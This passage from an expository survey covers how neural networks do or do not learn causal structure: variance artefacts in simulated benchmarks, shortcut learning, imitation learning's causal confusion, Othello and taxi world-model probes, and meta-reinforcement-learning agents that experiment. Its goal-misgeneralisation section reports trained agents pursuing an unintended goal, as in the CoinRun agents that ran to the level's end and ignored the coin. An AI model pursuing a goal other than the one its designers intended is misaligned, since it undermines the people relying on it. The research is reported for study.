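Simulated data can also contain clues that the simulator's designers never intended. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found one in benchmarks commonly used to compare discovery algorithms. Variables further down the causal order tend to vary more, because each one inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own.

Take A → B → C, where each effect has strength 1.5 and each variable has noise with variance 1:

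- A has variance 1.
- B has variance 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25.
- C has variance 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31.

Sorting the variables by variance gives the causal order without any causal reasoning. Many algorithms exploit this indirectly because they prefer the graph with the smallest squared prediction error. For A and B alone, the error is the variance of the supposed cause plus whatever variance remains in the supposed effect once the cause is known:

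| Scale of the data | Error for A → B | Error for B → A | Preferred graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56 | A → B |
| A in units ten times smaller | 100 + 1 = 101 | 3.25 + 30.77 = 34.02 | B → A |
| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 | 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 | Tie |

Changing the units of A can't change what causes what, yet it reverses the answer.

Reisach and colleagues found that, on average, variance increased along more than 94% of causal paths in their linear simulations. They then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. This method matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms, on the raw data. When the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, the algorithms that rely on squared error did far worse. In a real dataset of protein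 measurements, variance increased along only 57% of paths, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to causal direction. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C. Correlations tend to strengthen along a simulated chain, so guessing that the arrows point toward the stronger correlations beats chance, even on data that are ambiguous in theory. Generated tests of language models can also contain surface patterns.

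Reisach and colleagues studied algorithms that fit each dataset separately, but a network trained on simulated data could learn to use the same variance clues, since doing so lowers its loss. Montagna and colleagues rescaled their data for this reason. High scores on simulated graphs therefore need a comparison with a method that only sorts variables by variance, and preferably a test on data from outside the simulator.

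### Tests on gene perturbations

The largest such test here, *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022), uses gene-activity measurements from two lines of human cells, with about 160,000 cells in each. In most of these cells, an experimenter had reduced the activity of one chosen gene. There are 622 such interventions in one line and 383 in the other. The task is to infer which genes affect which others.

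Since nobody knows the true graph, Chevalley and colleagues score predictions against databases of known interactions and against cells held back from the algorithms. In the held-back cells, if an algorithm predicts an arrow from gene A to gene B, reducing A's activity should change B's, and a larger change earns a better score. For pairs with no predicted path from A to B, the benchmark counts how often reducing A's activity changes B's.

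The methods given interventional data did no better overall than those given only data from undisturbed cells. GIES did not beat GES, which is the same kind of algorithm but uses less informative data. GRNBoost, which uses decision trees to predict each gene's activity from the others and involves no causal theory, ranked first on one cell line. Sorting by variance ranked first on the other. So variance carried some information about these genes, though Reisach and colleagues found almost none in the protein data.

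The result gives reason to doubt that success on simulated data transfers to real data, but it doesn't prove that the interventional data were useless. Most of the algorithms couldn't handle so many genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on smaller groups, which hides common causes outside each group. Genes also form feedback loops, which a causal graph excludes, and the second score can't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other genes. Chevalley and colleagues report that teams in a later competition made better use of the interventions.

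This comparison did not include CSIvA or AVICI. AVICI's F1 score of 0.338 on simulated gene data was far higher than its rivals' scores, but AVICI had been trained on data from the same type of simulator.

### Estimating effects without a graph

Someone who wants to know the effect of a drug may not need the whole graph, but one approach still infers it as an intermediate step. *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations* (2024) passes the graph that AVICI infers to a second pretrained network, which infers the rule that determines each variable and can then simulate interventions. The second network performed about as well as methods that fit each dataset separately. Those methods also received AVICI's graph, so the comparison tests only the second network.

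Newer models predict the effects of interventions without outputting a graph. They are prior-data fitted networks, transformers pretrained on a huge number of simulated datasets. The user gives the network a whole new dataset as input, like examples in a language model's prompt, and the weights stay fixed. *Do-PFN* (2025) trains on millions of simulated causal models. For each one, the network sees observational data and must predict what would happen if someone set the treatment variable. *CausalPFN* (2025) trains only on data without hidden confounders.

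These models face the same limit as networks that output graphs. The table of a thousand cases in the first section fits two causal models, which give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.68 for Y=1 after setting X to 1. A network trained on a simulator that drew only these two models, equally often, would output 0.59, which is the best average prediction for the simulator's data but wrong for both models.

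A comparison in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) shows how much the training assumptions matter. In one setting, the data include the common causes. In the other, called front-door, a common cause is hidden, but the treatment's whole effect passes through a variable in the data, which is enough to work out the effect. The table gives the errors under the default conditions (lower is better).

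| Method | Common causes recorded | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| CausalFM (another pretrained model) | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| Best estimator built for the setting | 0.143 | 0.227 |

CausalPFN did better than Do-PFN when CausalPFN's training assumption held, and worse when it didn't. In both settings, an estimator built around the right formula did best, although its lead over CausalPFN in the first was within the reported margins of variation. The best estimator in the first setting uses TabPFN, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction, inside a standard statistical method for estimating effects, and the analyst supplies the causal assumptions.

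According to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), the theory for CausalPFN, Do-PFN and similar models proves at best that their estimates approach the truth as the data grow. It does not establish how the errors behave as that happens, which statisticians normally need to know to justify a confidence interval.

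## How can a network predict well without having learned the causes?

Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting the recorded answer and never shows it the correct causal graph. Any feature correlated with the answer in the training data can improve the prediction, whether or not it is a cause.

Suppose that half the photos in a collection show a cow. The shape in a photo correctly indicates whether it shows a cow 90% of the time, since some animals are partly out of view. The background (grass or no grass) is correct 95% of the time, and the two cues err independently. If the shape indicates a cow but there is no grass, the probability that the photo shows a cow is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 0.32. A network that has learned these statistics perfectly will therefore classify a clearly visible cow on a beach as probably not a cow.

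Going by the background gives the right answer on 95% of new photos from the same collection, and going by the shape does so on 90%, so the background does better on the usual test. In a collection where cows stand on grass no more often than anything else does, the background gives the right answer only half the time, while the shape still does 90% of the time.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what makes the answer right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing.

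A network could classify the training pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out pictures from the same source can't show which rule it has learned, because all three give the right answers on them. A test has to break the correlation between these features, for example by moving the shapes or changing their size.

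A network's design affects which rule it learns. In the star and moon network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, so it can easily use location. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. They add that the usual training loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

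Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The hospital was a confounder because it determined both the token and the mix of patients. More scans from the same hospitals would have contained the same correlation, which is why Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets alone remove shortcuts. Because these cases come from image classifiers and early language models, they don't show how often current systems learn shortcuts, but any network trained to predict can learn them for the same reason.

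### Copying an expert

A shortcut does no harm to a classifier until conditions change, but a network that acts can change the conditions itself. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two imagined driving networks. One sees the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the one with the dashboard covered drives well.

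Braking lasts for some time, so if the brake light is on in the recordings, the driver was braking a moment ago and is probably still braking. This makes the light an excellent predictor. When the network drives, though, the light comes on only if the network itself brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light, and notes that some researchers call this the latching problem. An intervention would expose the error, because switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

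De Haan and colleagues tested the same effect on five standard control tasks, though they did not build the two driving networks. The tasks were getting a car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In one version of each task, the network's input included the previous action, which the games showed as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Networks that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower.

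They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the driving game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which only one of two networks received the car's own past positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Collisions vary too widely to prove much, but the distances differ greatly. De Haan and colleagues cite two other driving studies in which adding history also made performance worse.

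Their remedy looks for the true causes of the expert's actions by intervention:

1. Describe each observation as n separate factors. Each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, which gives 2ⁿ candidate graphs.
2. Train one network on the demonstrations, hiding a random subset of the factors each time and telling the network which ones are missing. The network can then act according to any candidate graph.
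3. Let the network act in the environment with different subsets hidden, and record the total reward for each run.
4. Use linear regression to estimate how much each factor contributes to the reward, use the estimates to choose which subsets to try next, and keep the best subset.

Thirty factors have about a billion subsets, but the regression needs only one weight per factor. The reward is informative because it depends on what happens when the network acts, whereas the training loss measures only agreement with the recordings. If an expert is available, the method can replace the reward with the actions the expert would take in the situations where the candidate graphs disagree most.

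After tens of runs on the hill and hopping tasks, the method identified the correct causes and performed nearly as well as networks without the misleading information. A rival method that learns by matching the expert's behaviour needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on the hopping task. In the Atari games, running the network worked, but asking the expert did not help.

The method depends on separate factors to hide. When de Haan and colleagues blended the factors of the hill task by rotating them, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. For the games, they separated the factors with the kind of variational autoencoder that Locatello and colleagues found unreliable. They did not test the method on realistic driving.

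In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervene only on the system's starting state, so they need neither an expert nor a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause of the expert's actions, and they test it on two simple control tasks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes similar confusion in reward models trained on human preferences.

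### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent that learns by reward can also have this problem, even though it chooses its own actions. Those actions help only if they can separate the cause of the reward from whatever occurs with it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. In test levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal other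 than the one it was rewarded for.

The reward was correct. But in training, the agent reached the coin and the end of the level in the same runs, and it had no way to move the coin. Its experience therefore fit both goals equally well, even though that experience came entirely from its own actions.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them made the failure much rarer, and more randomisation helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Agents in a maze game needed more variation. They learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and continued to rely on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

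Saying that the agents ignored the coin slightly exaggerates. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end picked it up more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. To find out what the agents were pursuing, Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of the trained network, the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through it in all 114 cases. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

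In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Keys cause reward only while there are chests left to open, so an agent that has found this real cause can still act badly if it hasn't learned when the cause stops working.

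The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a different remedy, in which the agent keeps learning in the altered levels without reward information and comes to pursue the coin. This could help when designers can't vary the training levels in advance, though they would still need access to the new conditions.

### Networks that track a hidden state

These experiments show that networks can do well in training without learning the causes, but not that this always happens. Other studies look for causal structure inside networks trained on sequences from a known process, such as a board game. The hidden state of the process (in a game, the board position) determines what can come next. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes the question as still debated, though researchers increasingly use "world model" to mean an internal representation from which one could reconstruct this hidden state. A full causal model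 would also include the rules by which the state changes.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on Othello, a game in which players place black or white discs on an 8×8 board and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the board or the rules. After 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

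They then trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Simpler probes that use only a weighted sum of the activity were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained the simpler probes' errors. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A weighted sum can read the owner, but it can't combine the owner with whose turn it is to get the colour.

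A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's output for that square changed, and let the network continue. They repeated this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions then averaged 0.12 errors per position for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. The impossible positions are the stronger evidence because no game in the training data could have contained them.

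### The taxi network

Making legal moves in a game is, on its own, weak evidence that a network has done more than memorise patterns, although *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that networks' learning the rules of Othello from move sequences supports this view of language models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 squares, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

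Two stricter tests have been proposed. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations possible after only one of them.

The main example uses transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes. For new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and nearly every turn it predicted was legal. But it scored only 0.10 on the compression test, where 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

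Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal moves, as when a closed road forces a driver to detour. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

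A rough calculation suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first network fail. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 68% of such routes (0.99³⁸) would have no detour. That is almost the same as the 69% of routes that remained valid.

A forced detour is an intervention on the route. Shortest routes are limited observational data, since every move depends on the destination and nobody takes a wrong turn. Random walks are closer to a randomised experiment, because they show what follows many moves that a sensible driver would never make. The pattern was the same in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed the compression and distinction tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed them. But the random datasets were much larger (91 million random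 walks against 2.9 million shortest routes), so these results don't show how much of the difference came from the kind of data and how much from the amount.

### What the re-analysis found

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of their taxi networks had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this for the network trained on random walks. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the encoded position to match a different intersection one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the move that would reach the goal from that intersection, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

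On this account, the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. Its codes for more than 4,000 intersections overlap because they occupy a small part of the network's internal space. When the signal for the current position weakens, the code for another intersection can take over, and the network proposes a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly in situations that were rare in training, such as being far from the goal after many moves. Training routes typically began 9 moves from the goal, while the median distance in the tests was 32.

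To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a hard detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so weak position signals are probably not the only cause.

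They also compared networks trained on different routes:

| Training routes | Layers × width | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Streets recovered | Detour test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12 × 768 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with variations | 48 × 1,600 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 48 × 1,600 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks | 48 × 384 | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
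| Random walks, with an added training objective | 48 × 384 | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

The conclusion of Vafa and colleagues therefore holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. Even these networks contained a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination that influenced their moves. Representing this direction without having a reliable map may partly explain how a network can find excellent routes and still fail after one wrong turn.

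On random walks, the narrow network, with 88 million parameters, handled detours better than the wide one, with 1.5 billion. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on this task, while widening them made almost no difference. The same paper introduced the added objective in the last row of the table, which trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move.

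### Orbits and new tasks

A network might track the state well enough for its original task but not use it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning trained networks, which means training them further on small datasets. In the Othello version, they randomly label each board position 0 or 1 and fine-tune the network on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same position, and over many such datasets it should often give different answers for different positions.

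In their main experiment, they trained a transformer on simulated positions of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. When they fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, its predictions were poor. The formulas they found to fit those predictions looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. In Othello, networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the full board.

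The orbit result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without representing force. Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them in terms of force. Force also depends on a planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so representing force would help little if a network is trained only on positions. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the network had learned features of the motion that can be worked out from positions, such as acceleration.

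The Othello finding is compatible with the editing experiments, since a network can use the board to predict moves and still rely on something simpler in a new task. A tendency to group states by their legal moves also doesn't show that a network has no map. Beckmann and colleagues found such grouping for 91% of intersections in the taxi network trained on random walks, but the network could still tell the intersections apart. The grouping even made errors less harmful, because when the network mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other. The fine-tuning test is still useful in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on it also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the hidden state.

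## Do agents trained by reward learn to find causes by intervening?

The CoinRun agents chose their own actions, but none of those actions could move the coin. An agent might learn more about causes if it could set the variables itself, and if the causal graph changed from task to task so that no fixed strategy worked. Researchers can test this with meta-reinforcement learning, in which they train a network by reward on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one.

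During training, rewards slowly adjust the network's weights. The researchers then freeze the weights and give the network new tasks. A recurrent network can still learn quickly within each task. It carries a set of numbers from step to step, so it can store what it has just seen and use it later in the same task.

### The experiment with five variables

In the best-known experiment of this kind, by Dasgupta and colleagues, an agent has four steps to gather information and then takes a quiz. The five variables are numbered 1 to 5, and an arrow can run only from a lower number to a higher one, so there are ten possible arrows. Each has a strength of −1, 0 (no arrow) or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. A variable's value is the sum of its direct causes, each multiplied by the strength of its arrow, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Variable 1, which has no causes, is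 always hidden and can act as a confounder.

The network was small, with 192 recurrent units. Dasgupta and colleagues tested it on 408 graphs kept out of training. These were 12 random graphs and every graph that differs from one of them only in how the variables are numbered.

In the quiz, the agent knows which visible variable the environment has set to −5, and its reward is the value of the visible variable it picks. The other three average 0 across graphs, so picking at random earns −5/4 = −1.25 on average. An agent that only avoids the variable at −5 earns about 0, and to earn more it must predict which variable will rise. A version without memory only avoided the −5 and averaged 0.08.

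The most informative baseline was a calculation that received the exact joint distribution of the variables but not the causal arrows between them. It estimated the other variables as if the quiz variable had been observed at −5, not set to −5. Suppose A causes B with a weight of −1, A has variance 0.01, B has variance 0.02, and their covariance is −0.01. When B is observed at −5, A averages (−0.01/0.02) × (−5) = 2.5, so the baseline predicts 2.5 for A. But setting B to −5 has no effect on A, which stays near 0. In some graphs this error makes the baseline fail to choose a variable that would have risen to 5.

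### Three kinds of data

In the first experiment, agents received only observational data. Some saw ordinary samples, while a "conditional" agent could choose a variable and see a sample in which it happened to equal 5. This counts as observational because the variable's causes take values that are likely given the 5. The setup is artificial because, for a variable without causes, 5 is 50 standard deviations from the mean, and no real record would contain such a case. The conditional agent did better than the agents that saw ordinary samples, even one with episodes four times as long.

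In the second experiment, the agent itself set the chosen variable to 5. The third was the same, except that the quiz reused the random noise from the last information step, so the right answer was the variable that *would have been* highest in that step if the environment had set a different variable to −5. If two variables would both average 0, the right choice was the one with the higher noise in that step.

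The table gives p-values, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were equally good.

| Comparison | All test graphs | Where the advantage arose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional agent against the correlation baseline | p = 0.00006 | Only when the quiz variable had a direct cause |
| Interventional agent against the conditional agent | p = 0.06 | When the quiz variable shared a hidden cause with another variable (p = 0.00001) |
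| Counterfactual agent against the interventional agent | p = 0.00002 | Only when several variables tied for the highest average |

In each row, the better agent gained where causal theory predicts it should. The interventional agent's overall lead was marginal, but it was clear in the confounded graphs, where observational data are generally not enough. The counterfactual gain was reliable but probably small, because the noise is small. If two tied variables differ only by their own noise, picking the higher one earns about 0.06 more on average, while a correct causal prediction is often worth 5. The training also relied on rerunning the same case with the same noise, which only a simulator can do.

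In all three experiments, agents that chose which variable to set or observe did significantly better than agents that chose at random. In two extra experiments, the agents kept the same ranking on graphs of six variables, and interventions also helped when the effects were quadratic. Neither tested whether an agent trained on one family of graphs could handle another.

### What the agent may have learned

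The interventional task doesn't require a causal graph. Every effect is linear and every variable averages zero, so setting a variable to −5 has, on average, the opposite effect of setting it to 5. An agent could set each visible variable to 5 once and remember the readings. In the quiz, it would pick whichever variable had read lowest when the quiz variable was at 5. This would work even with hidden confounders. It would also explain why agents that chose their own interventions beat agents given random ones, since four random interventions miss any given variable (3/4)⁴ = 32% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues used −5 in the quiz to stop agents from relying on memorised results, but an agent could easily learn to reverse the sign.

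The trick can't explain the first experiment, because reversing the conditional agent's readings would only reproduce the correlation baseline's answers. The agent must have used the direction of the arrows. But in every graph, all arrows ran from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, so the agent could have learned during training that setting variable 4 never changes variable 3. That causal knowledge is correct for the whole family of graphs, but the agent need not have inferred it from the data in each episode. As with the networks that infer graphs from datasets, the assumption that made the problem solvable may have come from the simulator.

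Ordinary reward training, with no causal concepts built in, taught Dasgupta and colleagues' agents a procedure for gathering useful data and acting correctly on it in new graphs from one small family. The rewards support only this claim, which is narrower than the researchers' description of the agents as having learned to perform do-calculus, Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions from observational data. The rewards don't show that the agents represent a graph, or that they could find causes in a richer environment, where nobody has listed the variables or fixed their order.

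### Rewarding the correct graph

In *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, Sauter, Acar and François-Lavet (2022) rule out a simple lookup by making the agent state the causal graph. At each step, the agent can set a variable, observe, or add, delete or reverse an arrow in its current answer. At the end, it loses a point for every arrow that is missing or shouldn't be there, so it loses two points for a reversed arrow.

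They first used two graphs on three variables, X₁ ← X₀ → X₂ and X₀ → X₁ → X₂, in which each effect copies its cause. Observation can't distinguish these graphs, and neither can setting X₀ or X₂. The agent learned to set X₁ and then always gave the right graph. Here it clearly learned which experiment to run, although it only had to choose between two graphs it had trained on.

The main test used new graphs with random linear effects. The first three rows of the table show the average number of errors. The last row shows the average number of errors for an answer with no arrows, which equals the average number of arrows in a graph if every possible graph is equally likely.

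| | Three variables | Four variables |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 1.28 | 3.60 |
| NOTEARS (best rival on average) | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| Random graph | 4.43 | 4.80 |
| No arrows | 1.92 | 3.71 |

The agent did well on three variables. Interventions were essential, because a version trained without them averaged 2.6 errors. On four variables, the agent was significantly better than its rivals but hardly better than an empty graph. The rivals are also a weak standard, since they did worse than the empty graph on three variables.

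The method would be hard to scale up. With n variables, the agent has n + 1 + 3n(n − 1) possible actions, which is 41 for four variables and 19,041 for 80, the most that CSIvA handled when it was trained on the correct arrows. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge that larger environments would require changes to the method, and that the agent would need much more varied training to handle other kinds of causal rule.

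### Agents without an "intervene" action

In these experiments, the agent had an action for setting each variable. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, points out that an agent in a physical environment usually has no such actions. It can move and push things, and must find out which sequences of movements amount to an intervention. It should also be able to learn from interventions it didn't make. For example, if a falling broom hits a switch and the light comes on, a person can infer that pressing the switch would also turn on the light.

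Lansdell first trained an agent on three signals that switched on and off. The first signal triggered the second one step later. The third then followed, triggered either by the second or, after a longer delay, by the first. The agent had to identify which signal triggered the third. It couldn't tell by watching the undisturbed signals, but if something switched on only the second signal, it could see whether the third followed. The agent learned the task in a few thousand trials, both when it caused these disturbances itself and when it was only shown which signals had been disturbed. It also learned when the signals appeared as blurred pixels in an image, but this took nearly 50,000 trials if nothing marked the disturbances.

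The final task was an escape room on a 5×5 grid with three buttons, one of which opened a door. For 20 steps, the agent watched an object bounce between the buttons. It then had 10 steps to press the correct button and reach the door, too few to try all three. The agent couldn't copy the object's path because the object could move diagonally and the agent couldn't. After about 200,000 trials, the agent succeeded most of the time.

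This shows that an agent can turn something it has watched into a sequence of its own movements. It is weaker evidence of causal inference, because everything in the room that correlated with the door opening also caused it. The agent could have succeeded by going to wherever the white object was when the door opened. Lansdell also notes that the study didn't test whether the agent could divide a scene into objects and work out how to manipulate each one.

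### Alchemy

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Alchemy*, a video game in which the agent dips stones into potions to make them more valuable. Each episode has ten rounds, each with three stones and twelve potions. Hidden rules, called the chemistry, determine how each potion changes a stone's appearance and value. The game picks a chemistry from 167,424 possibilities at the start of each episode and keeps it for all ten rounds.

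Some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, potions of one colour always push stones in the same direction, and potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so an agent that tests the red potion can also work out what the green one does. An agent that had learned these regularities would need only a few experiments per episode.

Wang and colleagues trained two strong reinforcement-learning agents and compared them with an ideal player that keeps track of every chemistry still consistent with the evidence. The ideal player averaged 284.4 points, while the trained agents scored 140.2 and 156.2. A crude rule that dips stones into random potions until they reach the top value averaged 145.7. The higher-scoring agent did no better on a symbolic version that replaces the 3D scene with a list of features, even after a billion training episodes, so difficulty with vision or movement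 doesn't explain these scores.

The ideal player used fewer potions in the last round than in the first because it had learned what they did, but the trained agent did not reduce its use. The agent's dips revealed most of the chemistry, but it did not use this information. Its choices also showed no sign that it had learned about the opposite pairs.

When Wang and colleagues gave the agent the true chemistry as an extra input in the symbolic game, it scored close to the ideal player, so it could use causal knowledge that it had failed to acquire from reward alone. It also scored close to the ideal player, without extra information during the test, when they added training tasks such as counting the stones and potions of each type. The same agent could therefore learn the structure when it had training signals besides reward.

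Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, dropped reward training altogether. They trained a transformer to predict the next observation and reward in a million symbolic episodes of random play, a thousandth of the number that the reward-trained agent had used. A search procedure then used the transformer to simulate possible moves before each action. The score depended on how many simulated steps it could take per move:

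| Simulated steps per move | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 79.3 |
| 500 | 161.8 |
| 1,250 | 207.1 |
| 10,000 | 251.5 |

The taxi networks also learned more from random moves than from expert ones. Random play consists of interventions, so a network has to track each potion's effects to predict the results well. Scores also depended on how the knowledge was used, since the same transformer scored below the crude random rule with little planning and well above it with a lot.

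### Rewarding information

Most of these agents earned rewards for points or correct answers. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained transformers in settings where each action affects what the model sees next. They found that rewarding the final outcome and rewarding the process led to different decision policies.

Another option is to reward the agent for learning. A simple version rewards surprise, meaning observations to which a predictive model assigned low probability. Suppose an untested switch has a 50% chance of opening a door. Trying it yields one bit of surprise and one bit of information, and trying it again yields neither. But a fair coin yields one bit of surprise on every toss and no information about how the world works, so an agent rewarded for surprise will keep tossing it.

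*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward based on how much better a pretrained transformer predicts later observations when the current one is in its input. Observing a coin toss earns no reward, because it doesn't improve any later prediction. The paper tests this reward on a simplified version of Alchemy in which the agent could choose any stone and any potion in each experiment. When the results were deterministic, rewarding surprise worked about as well. When one type of stone gave random results, agents rewarded for surprise learned less about the rules than a random policy did, while the new reward still worked.

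Their theory shows that if each experiment's result depends only on the hidden rules and the current action, the new reward approaches the true information gain as episodes get longer. If results also depend on what happened before, as they do in most real environments, no reward built from a finite number of the transformer's predictions measures the information gain correctly in every case. Because the transformer learns from random experiments, Elmoznino and colleagues also expect its predictions to get worse on the more informative experiments that a trained agent chooses.

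## Can an agent learn to experiment by watching others do it?

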